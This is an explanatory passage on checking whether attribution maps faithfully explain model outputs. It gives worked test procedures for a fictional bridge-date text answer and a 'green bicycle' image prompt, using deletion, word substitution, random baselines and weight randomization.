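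In a breast-cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped in 48 per cent of comparisons across retrained models. In a set of loan data, however, the order within three correlated pairs never changed, because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. The paper's remedy is to average the attributions from about 25 models and accept ties, which would take a great deal of computation for a large generator.

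The theorem doesn't apply when someone explains one fixed model, because the ranking can follow that model's scores without ties. A computer has checked the proof, but that doesn't show that the scores match what the model uses. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves a broader limit, that a short explanation can't reproduce the whole behaviour of a good model in a sufficiently complex environment. However, an attribution for one output isn't meant to do this.

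### Testing one text answer

Suppose a document of eight equally long sentences says that a fictional bridge, the Tallis Bridge, opened in 1931. A model asked for the date answers "1931", and the analyst has an attribution map that ranks the eight sentences.

1. Define the score as the total log-probability of the tokens in "1931". Keep the question and the chat template fixed.
2. Change the date in the document to 1947 and let the model answer again. If it answers "1947", the sentence with the date is a known cause and should rank at or near the top.
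3. Restore the document, delete the two highest-ranked sentences and rescore "1931". Do the same for many random pairs, so that every comparison removes the same amount of text.
4. Repeat the comparison with unrelated sentences in place of the deleted ones.
5. Recompute the map with randomized weights, keeping the document and answer unchanged.

Suppose the log-probability is −0.1 with the full input, −3.2 without the two top-ranked sentences, and −0.9 on average without a random pair. If the analyst replaces the sentences with unrelated ones instead of deleting them, the last two figures become −3.0 and −0.8. In both versions, removing the top-ranked sentences lowers the log-probability far more than removing a random pair, so the ranking has passed a reasonable test of influence. If the ranking also puts the date sentence near the top and changes when the model's weights are randomized,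 the analyst has found no sign of failure.

If the date sentence ranks last and the map does worse than random pairs with both replacements, the explanation is probably wrong for this score, but the analyst should first check what the map was built to explain. A map for the last token of "1931" could correctly give most of its attribution to the earlier digits if they were allowed to receive any. If deletion and replacement give conflicting results, the test must be fixed before it can be used as evidence against the map.

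### Testing one generated image

Nguyen's experiments covered only text, so the following steps extend the same rule to images. Suppose the prompt is "a green bicycle beside a lighthouse", and a map over its words is meant to explain the bicycle's colour.

1. Use a detector to find the bicycle and a classifier to estimate the probability that it is green. This keeps a change of position from counting as a change of colour.
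2. Replace "green" with "yellow", "bicycle" with "scooter" and "lighthouse" with "windmill", one at a time. Score whichever vehicle appears, and count pictures without one separately.
3. Generate the original and the three altered prompts with the same 20 seeds. With 50 steps and two network passes per step, the 80 images take 8,000 passes.
4. Check a sample of the colour labels by eye.

Suppose the average probability of green over 20 seeds is 0.90 for the original prompt, 0.08 when "yellow" replaces "green", 0.86 when "scooter" replaces "bicycle" and 0.89 when "windmill" replaces "lighthouse". "Green" should rank first because replacing it lowers the probability most. A map that ranks "lighthouse" first has failed to explain this score, unless it was made to explain a different one, such as the picture's overall CLIP similarity to the prompt. If the classifier often calls yellow bicycles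 green, the test itself has failed. These averages may not hold for a single seed, so the analyst should check the original seed separately before explaining that picture.

Testing a heat map over the picture requires a different intervention. For an attention map of "bicycle", the analyst reruns the same seeds while blocking attention to that word from the brightest fifth of image positions, then from an equal number chosen at random. If the bicycle disappears much more often in the first set of runs, attention from the highlighted positions helped produce it. If both changes have the same effect, the test gives no evidence that the map shows where the word influenced the picture, though the map may still outline the bicycle correctly.
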